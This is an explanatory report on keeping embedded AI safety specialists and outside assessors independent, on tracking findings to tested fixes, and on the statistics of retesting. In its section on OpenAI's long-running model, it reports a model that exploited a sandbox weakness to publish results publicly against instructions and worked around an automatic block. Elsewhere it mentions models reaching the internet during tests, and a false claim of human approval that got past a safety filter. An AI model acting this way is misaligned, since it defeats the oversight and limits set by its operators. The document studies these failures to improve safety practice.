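The main objection to embedding is that an embedded specialist gradually stops seeing the team's faults, or sees them and keeps quiet. By the eighth week of her placement, the health insurer's safety specialist eats lunch with the claims assistant's engineers, worries about their launch date and may be hoping for a permanent job on the team. If she stops objecting, the company may not notice the problem, because her silence looks much the same as it would if the team had stopped making mistakes.

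### How a specialist stops objecting

The simplest reason embedded staff may not disagree is that their careers can depend on the product team. If the product manager writes the specialist's performance review, the specialist could lose a promotion by raising an objection that delays the launch. The testers in China whose managers hinted that the developers should win had this problem. Ali and colleagues, whose earlier research Ren and colleagues draw on, found that raising an ethical concern is often a personal risk, especially for workers from marginalised backgrounds. Interviews can show that this pressure exists, but not how many people gave in to it, because concerns that nobody raised leave no record.

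People can stay silent out of loyalty even when their pay is safe, because it's unpleasant to criticise the work of people you like, especially when they outnumber you. A tester from an outside firm told Ren and colleagues that the developers' side usually had more people in a company's internal tests, and that the resulting social pressure "can't really be avoided". But closeness doesn't always have this effect. An engineer who also red-teamed her own company's virtual try-on app described a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. Early versions of her app had failed to meet Apple's App Store standards, which may have made it easier for her to disagree because she could point to Apple's requirements instead of her own opinion.

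Shared assumptions are harder to detect because the specialist doesn't know she has stopped looking. One of Ren and colleagues' participants said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults related to that training, which makes them "less creative". The insurer's specialist could spend weeks on message shortening because everyone around her talks about it, and never ask what the assistant does with a photograph of a prescription.

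This is the most direct evidence that closeness makes testers less inventive, but it comes from one person, a 22-year-old university researcher who wasn't embedded in a company. Ren and colleagues didn't compare the attacks that insiders and outsiders tried. Another participant, an outside expert, described a related mistake. His manager told him not to bother with attacks already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed them. If nobody checks that they did, a tester who follows this advice could miss the attacks that ordinary troublemakers are most likely to copy.

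Several organisations in the study had also merged the red team's job with the blue team's. One engineer's group attacked its own app, then worked out where and how to repair it. This is efficient, but someone who helped design a repair has an incentive to believe it works.

The last cause is that the team diverts the specialist to ordinary product work. Three of the 17 participants were engineers who doubled as red teamers, and one of them described daily work that included monitoring data and testing the app's performance. A specialist who can program will be useful to a team in the month before launch, and each request for help will seem reasonable. Nobody in the study recorded how much testing time such requests took, so the evidence shows that companies combine the jobs but doesn't show that less safety testing gets done as a result.

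The causes call for different remedies, and a company can tell them apart with a small test. Suppose the insurer's specialist has reported nothing serious after eight weeks. Someone from the safety team who has never met the engineers could spend two days attacking the assistant, then go through the results with her. If she already knew about a fault but hadn't reported it, loyalty or concern for her career may have held her back. If the fault surprises her, she may have absorbed the team's assumptions. If she had planned the same test in week three but never ran it, she needs more of her time freed for testing.

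### OpenAI's reorganisation in 2026

The same questions arise when a company moves a whole safety organisation closer to the people who build its models, as OpenAI did in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which summarises a Wired report, Chief Research Officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis.

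Chen gave a practical reason in his memo. He wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more quickly, which had made the safety work harder than ever to coordinate. In a statement to Wired, he added that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

This argument is serious because testers who arrive after development can usually get only a filter or a patch. A safety team that answers to the same executive as the researchers should hear about a training run before it starts, and that executive can order both teams to act.

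The worry about independence is that Glaese is now responsible for both research progress and the safety teams that may need to slow it down. If the research and safety teams disagree, she can settle the dispute before anyone above her learns of it. A separate head of safety would have had to take it to someone more senior, which is slower but makes more people aware of the dispute.

It is unclear how much independence OpenAI's safety teams lost. Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this is the second time in less than two years that OpenAI has placed its safety organisation under a research lead, so the change may be smaller than it sounds. The organisation chart matters less than who decides the safety leaders' pay and whether they can go to Glaese's superiors without her permission, and OpenAI hasn't published either detail.

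In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. This was only weeks after the company's models had attacked Hugging Face. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* adds that OpenAI described the change as streamlining before its stock market listing, and that chief executive Sam Altman had asked employees to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. It also mentions that the departures of Heidecke and the company's ethics lead had prompted concerns that OpenAI was putting growth ahead of safety.

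OpenAI disputes the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, according to the updated version of Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, now described as head of safety. The Financial Times hasn't withdrawn its report. The update also says The Next Web should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its article.

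Both sides agree that senior staff inside existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The two sides disagree about whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

Having someone put the separate results together matters more than the name. Constantin originally argued that no single team now had the whole picture, while OpenAI's reply implies that Jain has it. A model that is fairly good at both finding software flaws and working for hours without supervision might be much more dangerous than either result suggests. A head of safety can catch this if she has staff and time to compare the subjects, but she may miss it if she only receives a summary from each leader.

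### What followed, and earlier cases at OpenAI

Preparedness work at OpenAI had already been through something similar. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that by April 2025, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had given up his job as head of preparedness to become an intern on a healthcare team. A spokesperson said that several teams now shared the preparedness work, which OpenAI had made its Safety Advisory Group responsible for overseeing. That group's leadership rotates every year. Candela's predecessor, Aleksander Mądry, had led the preparedness team from its founding in December 2023 until July 2024. In May 2024, OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to safely build AI systems more intelligent than people.

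Little is known about the effects of any of these changes. The sycophantic GPT-4o update came out the same month as Candela's announcement. But the preparedness team worked on catastrophic risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, so it would probably not have tested for flattery before the change either. The Hugging Face attack became public in July 2026, the month of the later reorganisation, but employees had warned executives about weak security months earlier. Neither case shows that moving the safety staff did harm.

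The later record is just as hard to interpret. Since the reorganisation, OpenAI has classed its Astra model as a critical cybersecurity risk and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which is what its critics wanted an independent safety team to achieve. But the company had just suffered a public failure, so it might have become more cautious under any structure. In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general alleged 80 loss-of-control incidents and an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. These are claims in a lawsuit, and most of the culture they describe would have formed before July.

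OpenAI could provide better evidence by publishing how often its safety teams recommended delaying a training run or a launch, and how often someone overruled them, in the year before the reorganisation and the year after. A fall in recommendations alone wouldn't prove that safety staff had become timid, because earlier involvement should prevent some problems, but it would be a bad sign if outsiders were also finding more faults.

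### Three dismissals

In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Nothing in the reports suggests that they were embedded in product teams, but their case bears on whether safety staff can disagree with an employer that controls their careers. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", while the researchers accused it of removing them because they put safety ahead of its corporate interests.

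Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had investigated the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no examples and put nothing in writing. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

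In its fuller statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says that the breach went beyond what the researchers described in their public letter, that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that its staff argue about safety every day. OpenAI didn't describe the breach, so outsiders can't judge who is right. An employer can have good reasons to keep such details private, and a dismissed employee may not know or reveal everything.

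The dismissals could discourage other staff even if they were entirely justified. Wang wrote that people still at OpenAI would conclude that they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups. No published survey of OpenAI's staff shows whether she is right, but her reasoning is plausible, because an engineer who doesn't know which conversation led to a colleague's dismissal may talk to outside groups less.

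The insurer can avoid some of this uncertainty by writing a page of rules, before its specialist starts, on what she may share, with whom, and which details she must remove first. If a manager accuses her of breaking a rule, she should get the accusation in writing, and someone outside that manager's reporting line should review it. The reviewer must be free to uphold a dismissal. Otherwise, anyone expecting bad news about their job could protect themselves by raising a safety concern first.

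### Assessors from outside the company

A company can also bring in people whose careers it doesn't control. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes assessments in which independent evaluators get access much like an employee's to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. Most outside evaluators so far have tested models through an external interface before release. Those tests show how a model responds to messages, but reveal little about whether the company would notice one of its own AI agents misbehaving on an internal network.

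The insurer's specialist is there to help a team fix its product, while an outside assessor is there to find out whether the company's claims about its safety are true and to tell people who can't check for themselves. The assessor can do this well even if the company fixes nothing. The two jobs also conflict, because an assessor who helps design a safeguard will later have to judge her own work.

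The first two embedded assessments were small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This is some of the best evidence that a newcomer sees what insiders miss. It would be stronger if Anthropic had also given one of its own engineers three weeks for the same task, since the extra time may have mattered as much as the outside perspective.

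In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face attack, spending six days on site at OpenAI. They couldn't send questions to the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues favour the method but report these limits.

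For the future, they recommend that assessors work continuously, get any information they ask for unless the company has a specific reason to refuse, and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive details from a report, but not findings that are only embarrassing, and the assessors would state whether the removals affected their conclusions. A named senior employee would be responsible for the company's response. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body, and eventually to a government body if nothing else worked.

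Charnock and colleagues support these proposals mainly with argument, the two pilots and the long use of on-site inspection in industries such as nuclear power, banking and meat production. They don't compare how well inspectors in those industries stay independent. Continuous assessment would also expose assessors to some of the same pressures as embedded staff. After a year in the same office, an assessor will have friends there and may want a job. Charnock and colleagues mention cooling-off periods, which restrict where assessors can work afterwards, mainly as a way to protect trade secrets, but these periods could also make assessors less tempted to please a future employer.

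### The pilots at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let in embedded assessors, and in September OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke of "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. The agreements include protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing a cooling-off period afterwards.

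Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* each describe the terms of the organization's own agreement. The table's details of the other two agreements come from OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the newsletter writer thezvi.

| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
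|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks from early December; no results about internal-only models in the public report |
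| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make improvements |

The first three mostly verify OpenAI's claims, while Goodfire's main job is to help OpenAI fix problems. That may well be useful, but it gives the public less reason to trust OpenAI's claims than verification does. The newsletter also repeats a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An assessor that might come to belong to the company it assesses has a conflict of interest, even if it behaves perfectly.

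Transluce's agreement is the most fully described. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access at any time. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. If OpenAI restricts what Transluce can publish, Transluce can disclose that the restriction affected its conclusions, and the full version still goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also complain to that committee directly.

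Critics argue that this falls well short of Altman's promise, and Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Even Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If other employees approach Apollo's staff, the staff have to involve OpenAI before a substantial conversation.

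Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. A company has a fair reason to want this restriction, because one employee's misunderstanding could otherwise appear in a public report as fact. But an employee who warns an assessor about a manager has to hope the assessor can find the evidence elsewhere.

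OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet, that the company expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Both sides can be right, since the pilots give outsiders more access than usual but are narrower than what Altman promised. Perhaps the most important criticism is the newsletter's point that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An assessor could find the alignment tests excellent without learning whether managers act on the results.

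OpenAI had also published principles for outside assessors in September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that these include time to fix problems before findings are published. Security testers have long accepted such delays because publishing an unfixed weakness helps attackers. The delay needs a time limit, or a company could keep a finding private by never finishing the repair.

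### Which safeguards to use

The table below lists ways a company can protect its own embedded staff. None appears to have been tested in a controlled study at an AI company, so the last column shows whether anyone is known to use them and what the results were.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | At the insurer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and promotion decided outside the team | Career dependence | The head of safety rates the specialist | Proposed here; no known result |
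| Second reporting line | Career dependence and diversion | She meets the head of safety every week and can refuse product work | Proposed here; no known result |
| Rotation | Loyalty and shared assumptions | She moves after 12 weeks, or after two years in a permanent post | OpenAI rotates the leadership of its Safety Advisory Group; effect unmeasured |
| Separate reviewer for release | A specialist who has gone quiet for any reason | Someone who never worked on the assistant decides whether it can launch | In use at several companies; mostly their own accounts |
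| Protected escalation | Career dependence | She can take a serious finding to a board member without her manager's consent | Part of Transluce's agreement; not yet used as far as is known |
| Outside tester | Shared assumptions | A colleague who doesn't know the team attacks the product | METR's pilot at Anthropic found new faults; no comparison group |

Moving the specialist's performance review out of the team is easy and should come first. But the head of safety won't see most of her work and will naturally ask the product manager how she is doing, which gives the product manager influence over her review again. The head of safety can reduce that influence by asking for facts instead of a rating, such as whether she attended the design meetings, which of her objections changed a decision, and whether any turned out to be wrong. A product manager who is angry about a delayed launch will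 find it harder to turn those answers into a bad review.

A second reporting line gives her two bosses, who may want different things in the same week. The company should decide beforehand whose requests take priority. The product manager could direct her daily work up to an agreed limit, such as one day a week of ordinary engineering, while the head of safety decides what she tests and what she reports. If nobody sets the limit, the boss who sits nearer will probably get most of her time.

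A permanent post is useful mainly because the specialist remembers why the team made its earlier decisions, and rotation works against that. A 12-week placement needs no extra rotation because it ends before most friendships become a problem. For permanent staff, it may be better to leave the specialist where she is and change the people who check her work. If a company has two permanently embedded specialists, each could attack the other's product for two days every quarter. That would take 16 of their combined 480 working days a year, or about 3%, and someone who doesn't share the team's assumptions would regularly test each product.

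A separate release reviewer, like an outside tester, can still catch problems after the embedded specialist has stopped raising objections, provided that the reviewer doesn't rely on her report. A reviewer who asks only whether the specialist is satisfied is approving the release on her opinion alone, so the reviewer should see the test results directly. Whoever helped design a fix also shouldn't be the person who decides whether it worked.

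Protected escalation takes almost no effort until somebody uses it, so it is hard to tell whether it works. If nobody has taken a dispute to the board in three years, managers may be resolving disputes well, or staff may be afraid to escalate them. The company can find out by asking staff in an anonymous survey whether they know the route exists, whether they have ever wanted to use it, and what stopped them.

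All of these safeguards make the specialist a little less part of the team. Engineers who know that she reports elsewhere may stop telling her about half-finished ideas, which she most needs to hear. The best answer is for her to tell them on the first day what she will and won't pass on. At the insurer, she could keep early ideas and ordinary mistakes to herself, but give a same-day report of anything that might put a member in hospital, after telling the engineers. Engineers can work with a colleague who has that duty, as long as they learn about it from her beforehand and not from their director after she has reported them.

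## Following findings to a tested fix and measuring uptake

The health insurer's safety specialist leaves the claims assistant team after 12 weeks, and the engineer who stopped the dose advice moves to another product. If a manager asks six months later whether the fix still works, somebody has to search old tickets and chat messages. A *register of findings*, a list with one entry per finding, avoids this. Each entry stays open until someone has shown that the fault is gone. A spreadsheet is enough for a small company.

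### What an entry records and who may close it

Most of each register entry repeats the written finding and names the person who must respond. The entry also records the date of each step of uptake and, for every retest, including those that failed, the result, the number of conversations and who ran it.

The version number in the written finding may not be enough later. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, points out that users of an online service often can't tell which version they have, and that a fault may be impossible to reproduce after a repair. The insurer should therefore also save the system prompt and filter settings.

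The date of each test matters too. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual check in which Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed a security-related test the next. The paper takes this as a sign of an unannounced change by the supplier, though ordinary random variation could also explain a single pass and a single failure. Nobody would have suspected either cause if the test dates had not been recorded.

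The two teams should agree on a short list of acceptable reasons for closing an entry:

| Reason for closing | What the register must show | What reopens the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | A passed retest, and another pass after the next update | The test fails on a later version |
| Risk accepted | Who accepted it, why, and an expiry date | The date passes, or the harm turns out to be worse |
| Duplicate | A link to the other entry, which stays open | The other entry's fix doesn't stop this failure |
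| Not a fault | The original tester's agreement | New evidence |
| Feature removed | A check that users can no longer reach it | The feature comes back |

The owner can mark a finding "ready for retest", but the safety team should close it. The team should not close a finding just because of three months of silence or one failed attempt to reproduce the problem. An assistant that gives dose advice in 28% of test conversations will behave properly in the other 72%, so a single test can easily miss the fault. A reopened entry should keep its original date so that readers can see the fault has recurred.

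### From 120 findings to 36

Suppose a company's safety team reports 120 findings in a year. All the numbers here are invented.

| Step | Findings | Share of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | 96 | 80% |
| Decided on | 84 | 70% |
| Fixed | 60 | 50% |
| Passed a retest | 45 | 37.5% |
| Still fixed after the next update | 36 | 30% |

The company could truthfully say that its teams respond to 80% of safety findings, or that they fix half, even though users get a lasting fix for only 30%.

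The gaps between the steps show where to look for the cause. Nobody acknowledged 24 findings, which suggests a problem with delivery or ownership. Of the 84 decisions, say 12 were refusals with a written reason and 72 were promises to fix, so teams broke 12 promises. Fifteen fixes failed a retest, perhaps because they were quick patches. Nine that passed didn't survive the next update, though an automatic test might have caught all nine.

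A finding from December may not have been through an update yet, so it would be unfair to count it as a failure. The company should group findings by the quarter in which testers reported them and follow each group for the same length of time. It should also record how long the fixes took, since fixing 30% of findings within a month is much better than fixing 30% within a year. One convenient measure is the *half-life*, the time it takes to fix half the findings in a group.

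Security testing provides figures on how often findings are fixed, though they concern security flaws rather than problems such as bad medical advice. The Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyses more than 16,500 tests that the security company Cobalt carried out at nearly 3,000 organisations. The typical organisation resolved 86% of its high-risk findings, but only 52% of findings across all severities. In tests of AI applications, organisations resolved 38% of high-risk findings, up from 21% a year earlier but still the lowest share for any type of test. The best teams took 10 days to resolve half of their high-risk findings, while the slowest tenth took 249 days.

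The report links faster repairs to continuous testing, and Cobalt benefits from that conclusion because it sells tests. The resolution rate also doesn't show whether fixes survived later updates. But the gap between AI applications and everything else is large, and it is hard to see how Cobalt would gain from exaggerating it.

### Weighting by severity

Two companies that each have lasting fixes for 36 of 120 findings can be in very different positions, depending on how severe the fixed findings were. The next table weights findings by severity, with 10 points for each critical finding, 5 for each high, 2 for each medium and 1 for each low.

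| Severity | Findings at each company | Still fixed at company A | Still fixed at company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| High | 24 | 5 | 15 |
| Medium | 50 | 12 | 10 |
| Low | 40 | 18 | 6 |
| Unweighted rate | | 30% | 30% |
| Weighted rate | | 24% | 47% |

Company A has mostly fixed confusing error messages, while company B has dealt with most of what could seriously hurt someone.

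The weights are arbitrary, since nobody can show that a critical finding is worth exactly ten low ones. A company that picks the weights after seeing the results can probably make itself look good, so it should set them at the start of the year. It should also always publish the counts for each level beside the weighted rate. For the critical level, a director learns more from "1 of 6" than from either percentage.

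### How people game a closure rate

Once a closure rate affects someone's bonus, the rate will improve faster than the product does. Some ways of raising the rate look like ordinary tidying up, and the people who use them may not think of them as cheating.

**Splitting** one cause into many findings can inflate the rate of lasting fixes. Suppose one of the 36 lasting fixes repaired a cause that had produced 40 bad conversations. If the safety team logs each conversation as a separate finding, the company has 75 lasting fixes out of 159 findings, and its rate rises from 30% to 47% with no extra work. Grouping findings by cause prevents this.

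An owner who is about to miss the deadline for a "high" finding can argue that it was really "medium", and sometimes they are right. The register should record both ratings and who approved the change, and the company should calculate its uptake rates from the original rating.

If the calculation excludes accepted risks, a team can raise its rate by refusing whatever is difficult. With 12 refusals left out, the rate is 36 of 108, or 33%. With 60 left out, it would be 36 of 60, or 60%. The company should keep accepted risks in the total and also report them separately.

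An assistant that still gives dose advice in 2% of conversations has a 36% chance of passing a 50-conversation retest with no failures. If its engineers can run the retest three times and submit the best result, the chance rises to about 74%. The register therefore needs to include every result, not just the last.

A closure rate can look good because the red team did little testing, since a team that finds nothing creates no open entries. The rate should therefore always appear beside the amount of testing behind it, such as tester-days or the number of conversations.

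### How many clean conversations are enough

The insurer's engineer has set the rule against medical advice to repeat with every message, and the safety team runs 50 long conversations on the new version. None contains dose advice. If the rate were still 28%, that result would almost never happen, so the fix has clearly lowered the rate, though not necessarily to zero.

To find how high the true failure rate could still be, the team calculates the rate at which such a clean run would happen only one time in 20. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean conversations in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% with *n* = 50 gives a *p* of about 5.8%. Dividing 3 by the number of conversations gives approximately the same result.

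The product manager earlier guessed that about 180 long conversations a month turn to the dose of a drug, which gives the last column:

| Clean conversations | Highest true rate still consistent with them (95% confidence) | Members who could get dose advice each month |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | About 10 |
| 150 (the agreed pass mark) | 2.0% | About 4 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 2 |

These are upper limits, and the true numbers may be much lower. Running 300 conversations instead of 50 takes six times as much computing, so the company may want to do it only for findings rated critical or high.

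If one of the 300 fails, the team can no longer claim a failure rate below 1%. To make that claim with one failure, it would have needed about 475 conversations. The team has to choose between these tests in advance, because extending a test whenever it goes badly makes a lucky pass more likely. For a harm this serious, the better response to one failure is to read the conversation and find out why it happened.

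The arithmetic also holds only if the conversations are independent and resemble what members really ask. Three hundred copies of one conversation about ibuprofen are weak evidence about replies on naproxen. If a second model judges the replies and detects only four in five cases of dose advice, 300 apparently clean conversations are consistent with a true rate of about 1.25%. A pharmacist could check the second model's judgments by reading a sample of replies, including some in which the testers deliberately wrote dose advice.

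### Testing again after every update

A model update can break things that used to work, even when the new version is better overall. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small, downloadable models. In the five updates they mainly studied, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. But on one set of programming tasks, the old versions solved 121 to 296 problems, and the new versions failed on 17 to 40 of those.

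They also looked for an easily measured warning sign, such as low confidence, that would show which answers an update was likely to spoil. No sign worked for every task and every update. In a trial, they sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, but only one of the three examples they highlighted showed a clear overall gain. So there is no good substitute for rerunning the old tests. The study covered maths, programming and multiple-choice questions, and used models far smaller than those in leading products, so the numbers don't predict how often safety fixes fail.

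*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models in scenarios about controlling a robot that attends to patients, and found that newer models generally broke the safety rules less often. The improvement was steady for Claude and GPT models but less regular for Gemini and Qwen. A company that installs a newer model can expect better behaviour on average, but a fault it recently fixed could still return.

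*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of tests that includes every important past failure. The triggers for running it include new models, new prompts, changes to how the product looks up documents, and major changes to the document collection. The last trigger is easy to forget because the software stays the same. If the insurer adds a new drug leaflet to the assistant's library, for example, the assistant has a new source of doses to quote. Results are compared to find broken rules, not differences in wording.

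### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) follows a group of findings through nearly every step. The company had trained a model to work alone for very long periods and let some employees use it under monitoring. Earlier models had usually stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round. In one case, OpenAI had told it to share its results only on an internal channel. After about an hour, it found a weakness in its closed test environment and published the results on a public site. In another case, it worked around an automatic check that had blocked it. OpenAI's launch tests had not caught this behaviour.

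The company paused internal access and turned the failures into new tests. It also found that the model got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and trained it to remember them better. A new monitor reads the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look harmless individually can be harmful together. The monitor can pause a session until the user has checked the actions.

For the retest, OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran them with the new safeguards. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that everything they missed was low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access.

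This is a better example of follow-through than most companies have published, but it is OpenAI's own account and the retest has gaps. OpenAI doesn't report how many situations it replayed, the detection rate, or a pass mark set in advance. It admits that the model doesn't misbehave in every replay, partly because of chance and partly because the copies of the original situations were imperfect. The severity ratings are also questionable. One "low-severity" action was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on that machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out. A rating based on the potential damage might have been higher.

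Evidence for the last step is thin as well. OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. But it has kept adjusting them to interrupt people less often, and each adjustment could undo the fix.

A fix also protects only the settings where a company has installed it. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during cybersecurity tests run by outside organisations, in settings with weaker safeguards than ordinary use. This is consistent with the July account, which concerned work inside the company. The disclosure suggests that a register entry should list every setting in which a model runs, including test settings.

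### Repeated testing by government institutes

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described how two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute, had tested its safeguards over many months.

The only figure for how long a fix took comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI found two security faults in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf. Combined with an attack on the model itself, the faults could have let a skilled attacker take over the session and act as the user on other sites. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the faults within one business day of the report. That is very fast, but it is a single example chosen by the company, and the faults were serious and came with a working demonstration.

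The UK institute's work on safeguards against biological misuse took longer. It began in May 2025 and continued through two product launches that summer. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to changes in the product, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to further training of the filters. OpenAI doesn't say how long these changes took.

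Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two different responses to findings, though it gives no repair times. Government testers had access to several successive versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. They found that a false claim of human approval could get past one version, and Anthropic patched the weakness. They also found a more general way to disguise harmful conversations, which led Anthropic to redesign the system to deal with the whole class of attack.

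Continued access seems to have helped the testers get to know the systems, partly because the companies gave them internal documents, versions with some safeguards switched off and, at Anthropic, the filters' scores. CAISI at first thought the faults in ChatGPT Agent were useless to an attacker, and changed its mind only after further analysis. A tester with a week might have stopped there. Access over several months also made retesting part of the arrangement, since the people who had broken one version went on to attack the next.

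By the end, according to OpenAI, the UK institute thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Its testers could still find attacks that worked on the full system, but developing one took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account.

Both accounts come from the companies, which chose what to include. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that its testers had deep access, but refers readers to the companies for details. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, credits CAISI's work with concrete improvements and points to the same two posts. Neither company compared continued access with a single round of testing. The testers also spent more hours than a single round would have allowed, which could explain much of the benefit.

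### How a finding arrives, and whether it gets fixed

Fix rates in software security seem at first to be strong evidence for working closely with the people who make the fix. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI systems that find software flaws, compiled the share of reports fixed under different programmes. One automatic testing service, built into the software owners' normal work, had 71% of its reports fixed within 90 days. Programmes that sent outside owners a few carefully chosen reports had 58% to 94% fixed, while those that sent reports in bulk had 5% to 26% fixed.

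In an even closer comparison, between some of the bulk programmes, owners had fixed 25% of the reports that Anthropic sent after an outside firm had reviewed them, and 5% of those it sent directly. According to the review, the difference shouldn't be credited to the route alone, because the programmes also differed in the software they tested and in the validity, severity and age of the reports. The outside firm presumably also threw out bad reports.

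The same doubt applies to every account of embedded staff. If teams with a specialist fix more findings, they may have been better teams to begin with. Resolving this takes controlled experiments, and Deng and colleagues found only two.

### A trial of embedding

In the cleanest design, a company randomly chooses which deployment teams get a specialist, then compares the share of findings that pass a retest in each group. Suppose that share is now 40%, and the company would consider embedding worthwhile if it rose to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if embedding does nothing, the company would need about 95 findings in each group if every finding were independent.

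Findings aren't independent, because those in one team share a product manager, a schedule and a codebase. If the team fixes one, it is more likely to fix the next. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, which is 0 when knowing about one finding tells you nothing about another from the same team and 1 when a team fixes all or none. With a correlation of 0.1 and 20 findings per team, the required number grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

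1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

The company then needs about 275 findings per group, or 14 teams with a specialist and 14 without.

Collecting more findings from each team hardly helps. With 40 per team, the design effect rises to 4.9 and the company still needs 12 teams per group. The correlation matters more, since the company would need about 10 teams per group at 0.05 and 23 at 0.2. A company can estimate its own correlation from last year's register before it plans the trial.

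Few companies have 28 deployment teams and 14 specialists to spare. A company with 20 teams and five specialists could compare five teams with the other 15, but it would have a good chance of detecting only a very large effect, a rise from 40% to roughly 66%. It would learn very little from a null result, because it could easily have missed a smaller effect.

The choice of findings can bias the trial, however many teams take part. An embedded specialist may report the faults her team is ready to fix. She may also prevent the easy faults, which would leave only difficult ones to find and make her team look worse. So the trial should count findings from a central red team that tests every product for the same time with the same instructions. It should record how many faults the red team finds as well as how many the product teams fix. Whoever runs the retests shouldn't know which teams had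 a specialist.

### Introducing specialists in stages

A more practical plan is to embed specialists in a few teams at a time and choose the order at random. With 20 teams, five specialists and three placements each per year, it looks like this:

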